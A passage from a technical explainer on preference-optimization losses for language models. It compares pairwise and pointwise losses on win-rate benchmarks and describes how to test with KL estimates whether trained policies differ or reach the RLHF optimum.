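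| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% |

On summaries, seven of the eight losses have win rates within 2.4 points of each other. With 500 test summaries, each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, so this test can't separate them. On Arena-Hard, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. If the ranking were unrelated to whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise, this split would have a 1 in 70 chance of occurring. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B.

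Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't improve the ranking. On easy tasks, the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard tasks, it has too little to benefit from a better loss. Differences between the losses would therefore appear mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Their extra experiments support this explanation, which they limit to fixed datasets.

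IPO and DPO differ by only 0.1 points on Arena-Hard, although they have different population optima. Tuning β separately for each loss brings those optima closer together, and a short training run does not necessarily bring either model near its optimum. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so the much larger models of 2026 might behave differently.

### Equal scores and equal policies

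A win rate reduces a distribution over responses to one number, so very different policies can have the same win rate. In the running example, the RLHF optimum is (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), and its responses beat those from π_ref 63.2% of the time. A policy of (0, 0.673, 0.327) has the same win rate, but it never answers A and answers B more than twice as often.

| Policy | Win rate against π_ref | KL from π_ref | RLHF objective |
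|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 50.0% | 0 | 0.70 |
| RLHF optimum | 63.2% | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| (0, 0.673, 0.327) | 63.2% | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The third policy scores lower on the RLHF objective than the policy before training. Plotting reward against KL divergence, as Rafailov and colleagues did, would show this. But two policies with the same reward and KL divergence can still differ if neither is optimal.

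A developer can check whether two trained policies are the same by comparing the probabilities they assign to responses. Averaging log(π₁/π₂) over responses sampled from the first policy estimates KL(π₁ ‖ π₂), and averaging log(π₂/π₁) over responses sampled from the second estimates KL(π₂ ‖ π₁). Language models provide these probabilities exactly, so the comparison needs no judge. Both directions are needed because if one policy has stopped giving a certain kind of answer, its own samples won't show what is missing.

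Two runs of the same method with different random seeds also end at different policies. The distance between a DPO model and an RLHF model should therefore be compared with the distances between two DPO models and between two RLHF models. If all these distances are similar, the choice of method made no detectable difference to the policy.

Two policies can agree with each other and still be far from the RLHF optimum. Measuring how far requires the learned reward r that RLHF used. A developer can sample many responses to each prompt and compute r/β − log(π/π_ref) for each, which is the estimate of log Z used in trajectory balance. If the values for a prompt vary, the policy hasn't reached the optimum for r. If they don't vary, that is convincing evidence of reaching it only when the samples include responses the policy rarely gives, so some should come from π_ref and from the other trained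 policy. For a DPO model, r should come from a reward model fitted to the same comparisons, and both methods should use the same β and π_ref.
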